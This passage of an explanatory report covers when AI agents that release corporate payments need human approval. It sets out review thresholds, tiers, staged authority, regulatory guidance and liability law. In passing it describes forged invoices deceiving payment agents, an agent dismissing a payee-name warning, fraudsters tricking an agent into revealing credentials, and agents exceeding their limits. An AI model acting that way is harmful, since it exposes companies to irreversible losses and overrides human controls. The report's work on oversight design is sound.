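| Established supplier, nothing unusual | 1 in 20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Recently changed model | 1 in 5,000 | $500,000 |
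| Unusual country or purpose | 1 in 2,000 | $200,000 |
| New payee | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Automatic checks disagree | 1 in 500 | $50,000 |
| Changed bank details | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |

The company should treat a payee as new until someone has confirmed its account. If the label expired after three payments, a fraudster could send three small invoices before a large one. After a change of bank details, payments should need review until someone confirms the new account through a contact the company had before the change. Otherwise, a $50 payment could end the reviews before a $12 million invoice arrived.

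Whether a country or purpose is unusual depends on the supplier's own history. Payments to 40 countries may be normal for a company, but a German supplier that asks for payment in a country where it has never done business deserves a call. IMDA recommends human approval for atypical behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. A company could similarly flag an invoice for more than twice the supplier's usual amount.

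The amount in the formula should reflect cumulative exposure. Twenty payments of $150,000 to the same account should count as $3 million, even if they are for different invoices. The company should keep totals for each supplier, agent and receiving account. Totals by account can reveal that supposedly separate suppliers share one account.

When two models disagree about whether to release a payment, one of them must be wrong. If each model has an error rate of 1 percent and their errors have the average correlation that Kohli measured, exactly one model is wrong on about 120 payments in 10,000. A person who reviews those 120 payments can correct up to 60 of the first model's 100 errors.

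A changed model may make errors that the previous version did not. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refined prompts, but even a small change in wording can matter if it affects how a payment agent responds to a refusal. The company should therefore test a change before deciding that it is minor, and lower the approval threshold while it gathers evidence about the new version.

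Each trigger adds to the approvers' work. If triggers select 4 percent of 50,000 payments a year, approvers have 2,000 cases, or 500 hours of work at 15 minutes each. But approvers who see more bad payments may be better at spotting them. A calibrated fraud model can select extra payments for review. However, the company should not let a low score cancel a fixed trigger such as changed bank details, because the model may have learned from records that the fraudster has corrupted.

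### Sorting payments into tiers

Companies already sort other work this way. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software company, classified its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

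Even small payments can be irreversible, so the company has to rely more on the amount and the evidence about the payee to decide which ones need a person. Certavixx Technologies puts payments in the highest of its four tiers of authority and argues that good controls elsewhere cannot make up for a lack of dual control over material amounts. The same principle should apply to individual payments, so each belongs in the strictest tier that any of its features requires. Ten years of good relations with a supplier, for example, do not make up for an unconfirmed account.

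| Tier | Illustrative payments | How the company releases them |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Up to $200,000, unless a trigger requires review | Software releases them, and people later review a random sample |
| Delayed release | $200,000 to $2 million, unless a trigger requires review | Software releases them after four working hours if nobody objects |
| One human approver | $2 million to $10 million, or above the break-even amount for a trigger | One person decides after checking evidence outside the payment file |
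| Two human approvers | Above $10 million, above 5 percent of the company's cash, or above $1 million to a recently changed account | Two people decide after checking different evidence |

The $10 million limit for a second approver comes from the same formula. A second approver helps only with wrong payments that the first one accepts. If the second catches 20 percent of those and each review costs $40, the break-even amount for an ordinary payment is $10 million. If the second catches half, because the two people work from different evidence, the break-even amount falls to $4 million.

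Hard blocks apply in every tier, so even two approvers cannot release a payment to someone on a sanctions list.

### Alternatives to approving each payment

A person can sign an authorisation in advance and let software make the payments it covers. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, pays its staff this way, according to a case study from IMDA. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director signs a digital authorisation. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

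A payment can fit a mandate that a person approved in advance and still be wrong. A payroll total can be correct even if one salary goes to a fraudster's account. Circumstances can also change after the person signs. A mandate for supplier payments should therefore name the supplier's account and end if that account changes, which would send the $12 million payment back to a person.

A mandate can make review worthwhile for payments that are too small to review separately. Twelve monthly payments of $500,000 are each below the $2 million break-even amount, but together they total $6 million. If the account in the mandate is false, all twelve could go to the wrong place, so one review at the start is worth its cost.

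With delayed release, software holds a payment for a set time and sends it unless someone objects. The main risk is that nobody checks the payment during that time. If staff examine one in five waiting payments and catch half of the wrong ones among them, they stop only 10 percent of wrong payments. A fraudster can also send an invoice just before a holiday, so the company should count only working hours towards the delay. Delayed release is a useful extra check on payments that the company would otherwise send immediately, but a poor substitute for having a person approve a payment to a changed account.

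The company can also review a sample of payments after release. Dayos audits a selection of its automated IT decisions every two weeks and can correct the mistakes it finds because those actions are all reversible. A company that finds a wrong payment this way, however, may already have lost the money.

Suppose reviewers examine one in ten released payments and recognise half of the wrong ones they see. Each wrong payment then has a 5 percent chance of being caught, so on average 20 will go out by the time reviewers catch one. Those 20 payments would total $200,000 at $10,000 each and $240 million at $12 million each, although with payments that large a supplier would probably complain long before then. Sampling is therefore suitable for small payments and for finding recurring faults, but it cannot protect an individual large payment.

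### Widening authority in stages

Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced AI programming agents in stages, according to IMDA. It first allowed only its own employees to use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built the monitoring and controls needed for wider use. It is now extending access to other agencies and will later include outside contractors.

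A company could do the same with payments. The next table gives possible stages.

| Stage | What software may release | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without authority | Nothing; it records its decisions while people approve every payment | Hard blocks and the emergency stop work in a test system |
| Internal transfers | Transfers between the company's own accounts | The recorded decisions match verified outcomes, and staff have practised reversing a transfer |
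| Small supplier payments | Up to $100,000 to confirmed accounts | 3,000 similar payments without an error, and a high catch rate on planted errors |
| Larger supplier payments | Up to $2 million to confirmed accounts | 60,000 similar payments without an error, and tests with skilled forgeries of that size |

The payment counts come from combining the break-even formula with the 3/n bound on the error rate. After n payments without an error, a cautious company can use 3/n as its value of p. With the other inputs unchanged, it can then justify a threshold of about $33 multiplied by n. It needs about 3,000 error-free payments for a threshold of $100,000, 60,000 for $2 million and 360,000 for $12 million.

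One error among 60,000 payments would reduce the justified threshold from $2 million to about $1.3 million. The company should wait before counting a payment as correct, because a supplier may take weeks to report missing money. It cannot treat 60,000 small payments as evidence about large ones, since large payments may attract more skilled fraudsters. The company can collect better evidence by having the software record what it would have done with larger payments while people still decide on them.

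A named executive should approve each new stage and set a date when the system's authority ends unless someone renews it. Certavixx Technologies recommends that a firm record the conditions of use and an expiry or review date when it authorises a system. Reducing authority should be quicker than granting it. A wrong payment, a failed test or an unexplained rise in refusals should automatically return the system to the previous stage, and only people should be able to restore the wider limits.

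### When nobody answers

If nobody answers an approval request, the payment should not go out. The company can usually send a late payment the next morning, but it may never recover a wrong one. If payments went out without an answer, a fraudster could avoid the approver by choosing a night or holiday, or by flooding the approver with other requests.

If the supplier charges 8 percent annual interest on late payments, delaying a $12 million payment by one day costs about $2,630. Releasing it without review costs more on average if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 3,650, again assuming that the company would lose 80 percent of the money. When bank details have recently changed, the illustrative chance is 1 in 100, so waiting is clearly better. For an ordinary payment with a 1 in 20,000 chance of error, waiting costs more on average, but the chance of error would rise if fraudsters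 learned that payments are released when no reviewer responds.

For payments that cannot wait, such as margin calls, the company should approve a narrow mandate in advance and appoint a deputy who can answer requests. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action that has no approval policy. Unanswered requests should expire so that a late approval cannot release a payment whose details or circumstances have changed. The agent can then submit a new request with current evidence.

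## What financial regulators expect and who bears a loss

Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Singapore have not banned firms from releasing large payments that no person has approved. They expect firms to control such payments and hold firms responsible when the controls fail. Most of what regulators have published on AI agents is guidance. The binding rules are mainly older laws on payments, accounting and personal data, which lawmakers wrote with human users in mind.

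The newest guidance is *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 24 November 2026. The table compares it with the other main instruments.

| Instrument | Issuer and date | Binding? | Human approval of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sound Practices*, final version | FSB, October 2026 | No | Firms should set risk-based triggers for human approval |
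| SAFR | MAS with industry, July 2026 | No | A person decides the cases that the checkpoint escalates |
| Proposed guidelines on AI risk management | MAS, November 2025 | No, but MAS can consider them in supervision | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* | FINRA, December 2025 | No new duties | Brokers should consider where a person belongs in the loop |
| Model-risk guidance | US banking agencies, April 2026 | No | None; excludes generative and agentic AI |
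| Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b) | US Congress, 1977 | Yes, for listed companies | Management must authorise transactions, generally or specifically |
| *Our approach to Agentic AI* | FCA, November 2026 | Explains existing rules | Firms should consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs |
| AI Act | EU, 2024 | Yes | Human oversight of high-risk systems, which do not include payment approval |
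| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | EU, 2016 | Yes | Human intervention in some decisions about individuals |
| Second Payment Services Directive | EU, 2015 | Yes | The payer must authenticate most electronic payments |

### Laws that come close to requiring a person

American listed companies must have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". Specific authorisation is a decision about one payment, while general authorisation is a policy that covers many payments. A written mandate for an AI agent could plausibly count as general authorisation, in which case the law would not require a person to approve the 12 million dollar payment.

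The company would still have to show that its controls work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management assesses the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor does too. An auditor who relied on the approver's signature will want to know what has replaced it.

Securities rules require a person only at particular moments. The American market access rule and the EU's standards for algorithmic trading both let software send orders within preset limits. But under the EU standards, a trading program must shut down after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee restarts it. If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A payment system could use the same rules for restarts and blocked orders.

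Some lending rules are stricter. German supervisors have long required two approvals for riskier loans, one from the department that deals with the customer and one from a separate department. In 2022, the Reserve Bank of India set a limit of 15,000 rupees, then about 190 dollars, above which customers had to authenticate most recurring consumer payments each time. These rules show that regulators can require two approvals or set an approval threshold when they want to.

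### The FSB's draft and final guidance

The FSB's June draft came closest to an international approval threshold for AI agents. It listed three controls for agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money:

- human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value;
- restricted access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
- audit trails of agents' transactions.

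The first two controls would lead to different systems, because a firm that needs a person to carry out every payment cannot fully automate even small ones. The FSB named no amount and did not explain when a firm should choose one control over the other.

Elsewhere in the draft, the FSB said that human-in-the-loop approval suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, and that human-in-command oversight is meant for highly autonomous systems such as agents. The Asian Banker read the draft as favouring high-level oversight of agents over approval of each decision. A large payment by an agent fits both descriptions, because the system is autonomous and accuracy matters more than speed. The section on transactions has more specific advice for that case.

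The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final version of 15 October, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. CNA does not report whether the final version keeps the draft's value threshold, access restriction or audit trails.

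Risk-based triggers can catch cases that a value threshold would miss, but they leave more to the firm's judgement. A firm could class the $12 million payment as low-risk because it fits the mandate.

The FSB also removed its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The draft had used the phrase to describe adapting personnel controls to agents. A firm could have stretched the comparison to argue that two agents satisfy the maker-checker rule as two employees do. In the replacement text, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

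Neither version is binding. In the draft, the FSB called its practices a menu and said it did not intend to set an international standard. It also advised smaller firms to adopt only the practices relevant to them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body for securities regulators, issued an AI toolkit in May 2026. IOSCO cannot make rules for individual firms, so the toolkit binds a broker only where a national regulator turns it into a rule.

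Much of the industry wants the guidance to stay flexible. JPMorgan Chase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with the board's approach. GFMA supported a consistent international approach but objected to turning the practices into prescriptive rules. One good reason for flexibility is that a single amount would suit few firms.

Flexible guidance makes it hard for a supervisor to tell a careful firm from a careless one by reading their policies, because both have set "risk-based triggers". A middle course would let each firm choose its trigger amount but require it to give its supervisor the evidence for that amount, such as how often its approvers catch planted errors.

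### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions MAS regulates and cover AI agents as well as older models. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and each firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issues the final version.

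Under the proposal, a firm judges how much each system matters by the harm it could do, its complexity, and how much the firm relies on it. Removing the human approver increases the firm's reliance on the system, so the same payment model would need stronger controls than it did when it assisted a human approver. The proposal does not require a person to approve payments above a particular amount.

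Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses a firm's risk. SAFR has less legal weight, since MAS published it as an industry reference. A bank could adopt SAFR's checkpoint to help meet the guidelines on oversight, but doing so would not prove that the bank had met them.

### The United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's 2026 *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* lists risks of AI agents, including acting without human validation and approval, exceeding their authority, and making decisions that are hard to trace. The report suggests that brokers consider where to place a person in the loop, how to monitor agents' access to systems, and how to limit and record what the agents do.

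FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, and its report created no new duties. A broker that lets an AI agent move customers' money therefore needs a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep that activity lawful.

Banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance covers a conventional model that scores the supplier payment for fraud, but not a language model that reads the supplier's letter and reviews the same payment. Banks' use of agents is still subject to supervision, because banks have a general duty to operate safely and soundly.

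### Britain

The FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. In a 2026 speech, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, it promised "no new rules" and said another group of firms would work with it to test AI products, including agentic payments.

The FCA's November guidance tells firms to prepare for customers who use agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. The FCA thus leaves the choice to the bank, which helps explain why banks can respond as differently as the American ones have.

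The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For AI, those steps include understanding the risks, overseeing its use effectively and having suitable escalation arrangements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA also expects firms to show that they can manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations".

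The regime covers managers at banks and other financial firms, but not the finance director of a manufacturer, who can raise the company's approval threshold without answering to the FCA. That director still owes duties to the company under company law.

In October, the FCA published 20 case studies of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the case studies create no new requirements. The FCA found that firms that use AI responsibly clearly define their human oversight and the triggers for escalation. It also plans to extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Reports of near misses from many banks could reveal a weakness in a shared model well before any single bank had enough cases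 to notice it.

Since 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, has expected larger banks to name a senior manager responsible for model risk. The Legal 500 reports that in a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80 percent of 105 firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The respondents may not represent the whole sector.

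### The AI Act and decisions about individuals

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. In finance, the list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance. It does not include payment approval, and it makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud.

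The Act therefore classifies a model as high-risk if it decides whether a shopkeeper personally qualifies for a 10,000 euro loan, but not if it releases 12 million dollars to a supplier. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which have little to do with the size of a company's loss.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally requires people to be able to understand, supervise and stop the system, but not to approve every result. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law exempts some police and border control uses from this rule.

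Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and applies to a decision if three conditions hold:

1. The decision concerns an individual, not a company.
2. Software makes it without meaningful human involvement.
3. It has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Firms may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

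The $12 million payment falls outside Article 22 if the supplier is a company. Article 22 might cover an automated decision to freeze an individual's account or to refuse payment to a self-employed contractor, particularly if the contractor depends on the money.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 if a person approves it carelessly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. European data protection authorities also expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms automate a wider range of significant decisions if they provide safeguards.

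### Authentication tied to amount and payee

Payment law regulates the approval itself more closely. Under the EU's Second Payment Services Directive, a payer must normally prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical feature, such as a fingerprint.

For online payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows both to the payer and generates a code for that payment, which stops working if anyone later changes either one. For a file of many payments, the code is tied to the total amount and the listed payees. The code is similar to the hash that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose for recording a human approval.

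The code proves which payment the payer approved, but not that the payee is the right one. In the supplier example, the company would authenticate a $12 million payment to the fraudster's account, and the code would be valid.

An agent that held both a password and a digital key could technically meet the two-factor test, but it is less clear that the payer would have consented to the particular payment. Freshfields (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a holiday in Argentina below a certain price and pay with the card that earns the best rewards. The user agrees to a goal and a maximum price before anyone knows the final price or which company will be paid.

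British law has the same difficulty. According to Payment Expert (2026), starting a payment requires the customer's explicit consent, and the existing rules on standing authorities only partly fit an agent that acts on its own in many situations. Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation. The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents. The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA commissioned, recommended a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, and the FCA plans to create one.

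EU rules already let banks skip individual authentication for businesses that pay through dedicated corporate systems, if the national authority is satisfied that these systems are at least as secure as the usual procedure. Many treasury systems send payments to banks this way, with software signing each file. A company could connect an AI agent to such a system, but an authority that accepted the system's security when employees prepared the files might reasonably want to examine it again.

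### Business transfers in the United States

Regulators' guidance on human oversight mostly concerns how a firm controls its own agents. Responding to the FSB's draft, the consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft did not address what happens to a consumer's payment rights when an agent acts without authority. The answer depends on older payment law and differs between businesses and consumers.

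For business transfers in the United States, the main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted and which Regulation J applies to Fedwire. It usually gives these results:

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent pays the false account in the supplier record | The company |
| The agent exceeds a limit that only the company knew about | The company |
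| The agent exceeds a limit that the bank had agreed in writing to enforce | The bank |
| The agent sends the same order twice | The company, unless the bank skipped an agreed check that would have caught it |
| A thief sends an order, and the bank followed a reasonable security procedure | The company, unless it proves that the breach did not come through its own people or systems |
| The bank sends a correct order to the wrong account | The bank |

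The first question under Article 4A is whether the company authorised the order. Under American law, an AI agent is not a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a court would probably treat an order from the company's own AI agent as the company's order, even if the AI misread the invoice.

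If the company did not authorise the order, who bears the loss depends on the security procedure it agreed with its bank. The bank can still charge the company if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed, in good faith, both the procedure and any written instruction from the company restricting payments. A company can therefore protect itself by giving the bank the agent's limits in writing, instead of keeping them only in its own software.

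In 2010, thieves took $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that had twice declined its bank's offer of dual control, which requires two people to approve each payment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company had to bear the loss. If a company switches off dual control so that an AI agent can pay alone, and someone steals the agent's credentials, the bank could argue that the company must bear the loss too. The bank would have to show that dual control was a reasonable procedure to offer and that the company had agreed in writing to be bound by the weaker procedure.

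Patco, a construction company in Maine, had more success. Thieves withdrew about $589,000 from its account in 2009. The bank's software had given the withdrawals unusually high risk scores, but nobody at the bank reviewed them or told Patco. In 2012, another federal appeals court found the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. A bank that relies on automated scores can therefore lose its protection if it does not act on them.

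The case most like the 12 million dollar payment is *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*. Studco, a building-products company, received a forged email with new bank details for its steel supplier and sent about 559,000 dollars to what was actually an individual's account at the credit union. A trial court ordered the credit union to pay, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 2025.

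Under Article 4A, the receiving bank may rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. The credit union's software had flagged mismatched names, but nobody had read the warnings, and the appeals court held that the law requires actual knowledge. A company that pays into a fraudster's account therefore has little chance of recovering the money from the receiving bank. Its main hope is to reach the fraudster before the money leaves the account.

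The company can face a penalty as well as a loss. American sanctions law allows civil penalties even if the payer did not know that the payee was under sanctions, and a company cannot avoid liability by showing that an AI system chose the payee. The maximum penalty can be twice the value of the payment, and the government can consider the quality of the company's compliance programme when it sets the amount.

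### Consumer transfers in the United States

Consumers have more protection under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal accounts. If a thief makes a transfer with a lost card, a customer who tells the bank within two business days loses no more than 50 dollars. The limit rises to 500 dollars for slower reports, and there is no limit for transfers that happen more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft. Regulation E does not cover Fedwire transfers, so Article 4A usually governs large wires sent by consumers.

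The protection weakens if the customer gives someone else access to the account. Suppose a customer gives an AI assistant a banking password to pay bills of up to 1,000 dollars, and the assistant sends 9,000 dollars to the wrong person. If the assistant were human, the official commentary on Regulation E would make the customer liable for the full 9,000 dollars, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting the assistant's transfers. The rule refers to a "person", which includes a company, so it is unclear how it would apply to software the customer runs alone.

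Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer, but they cannot completely remove this uncertainty. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, voids any agreement by which a consumer waives its protection. If a court decides that a transfer was unauthorised under the Act, the bank's terms cannot make the customer pay for it. But if the customer shared the password willingly, Regulation E itself may treat the transfer as authorised.

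It is harder to determine who bears the loss if a fraudster tricks an agent into revealing the password. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has advised that a customer who gives up a password because of fraud has not willingly furnished it. The customer could argue that this also applies when the fraudster deceives the customer's software.

### Losses in Europe and Britain

EU law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss, or all of it in cases of fraud or gross negligence. The bank must prove gross negligence, and a record that someone used the correct credentials is not always enough. Courts will have to decide whether giving credentials to an AI agent is gross negligence. The answer may depend on whether the bank offers a safer connection for agents.

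Business customers can agree to give up some of these protections, including the limit on the payer's losses and the rule that the bank must prove its case. Before connecting an agent, a treasury should therefore check its bank agreement to see which protections still apply.

The forged letter causes a different kind of loss, because the company authorised the payment. If the bank sent the money to the account number it was given, EU law treats the payment as correctly executed, and the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, however, a euro-area bank that fails to compare the payee's name with the account, as required, must refund a payment that went wrong as a result.

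If the bank warns of a mismatch and the payer continues anyway, the payer bears the loss. If an agent dismisses such a warning, the company could therefore lose its claim. Businesses can opt out of the check when they send payments in bulk. A company that opts out for a file containing the 12 million dollar payment would lose both the warning and the possible refund.

Britain goes further for consumers who are deceived into making a payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who sent money within the country, up to 85,000 pounds per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The scheme also covers charities and very small businesses, but not larger companies such as the one in the example. Because it was designed for people who are tricked, the bank might dispute whether it applies if a forged invoice deceives a customer's AI agent and the customer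 never sees the invoice.

The question of who bears a loss also arises in *agentic commerce*, where AI agents make ordinary purchases. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for these purchases as unresolved. It notes that the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents.

*Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) is the leading British case on payments outside the reimbursement scheme. Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send 700,000 pounds to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out a customer's clear and authorised instruction and does not have to question whether the payment is wise.

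The court distinguished cases in which the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that someone acting for the customer is defrauding that customer. The bank must then hold the payment and make enquiries. An AI agent also acts for the customer, but in the supplier example it is deceived rather than dishonest. A court could treat the agent's order as the company's own, as in Philipp's case. Alternatively, it could find that the bank had reason to think the agent was acting outside its authority and should have asked a person at the company.

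### Contracts with banks and AI suppliers

Business law lets the parties settle many terms themselves, so the contract often determines who bears a loss. A bank that has to refund a customer for mistakes by the customer's AI agent will want to limit the agent's payments or require a person to approve them. If the customer bears the loss, the customer has more reason than the bank to check the payments.

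In the earlier example, the company lost 80 percent of a wrong payment, and human review paid for itself on payments above 2 million dollars. If the bank covered most losses and left the company with 20 percent, the same formula would raise the company's break-even amount to 8 million dollars. The total loss would be the same, but the company would have less reason to prevent it. A bank that offers such cover should therefore insist on its own approval threshold.

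A company might also try to recover the loss from the supplier of the AI system. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a company paying 200,000 dollars a year could recover less than 2 percent of a 12 million dollar loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not companies for purely financial losses from a wrong payment.

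### Whose knowledge counts

Several of these rules depend on what someone knew. The receiving bank in *Studco* was not liable because no person there knew about the mismatch. When software alone handles a payment on both sides, a court first has to decide whose knowledge matters. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute about automated cryptocurrency trading.

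In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut its trading platform off from outside market prices. Few orders were left, and the platform began to close the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. B2C2, a firm that traded on the platform, used its own software, which had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when it found too few orders. The software offered to sell ether at that price, and the platform accepted on the customers' behalf. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for some 309 ether, around 250 times the market rate.

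Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

Four of the five judges judged the case by the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or deliberately avoided knowing, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. They found that he had not, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought it was enough that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

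The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The programmer had in effect made the decision in advance. The same reasoning suits a fixed rule in a payment system. If a manager writes a rule that releases payments despite a name mismatch, a court could ask what the manager knew about the likely results.

A language model's decision is harder to trace to one person. The developer who trained it did not foresee the supplier's letter, the finance director who wrote the mandate did not read the letter, and the employee who maintains the agent may have known about neither the letter nor the mandate. Mance's approach may suit AI agents better because it depends on what a reasonable person would have recognised, not on finding a programmer. It would also be stricter on firms that let software handle warnings, since a reasonable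 employee would have asked questions on seeing a 12 million dollar payment addressed to a steel company arrive in an individual's account.
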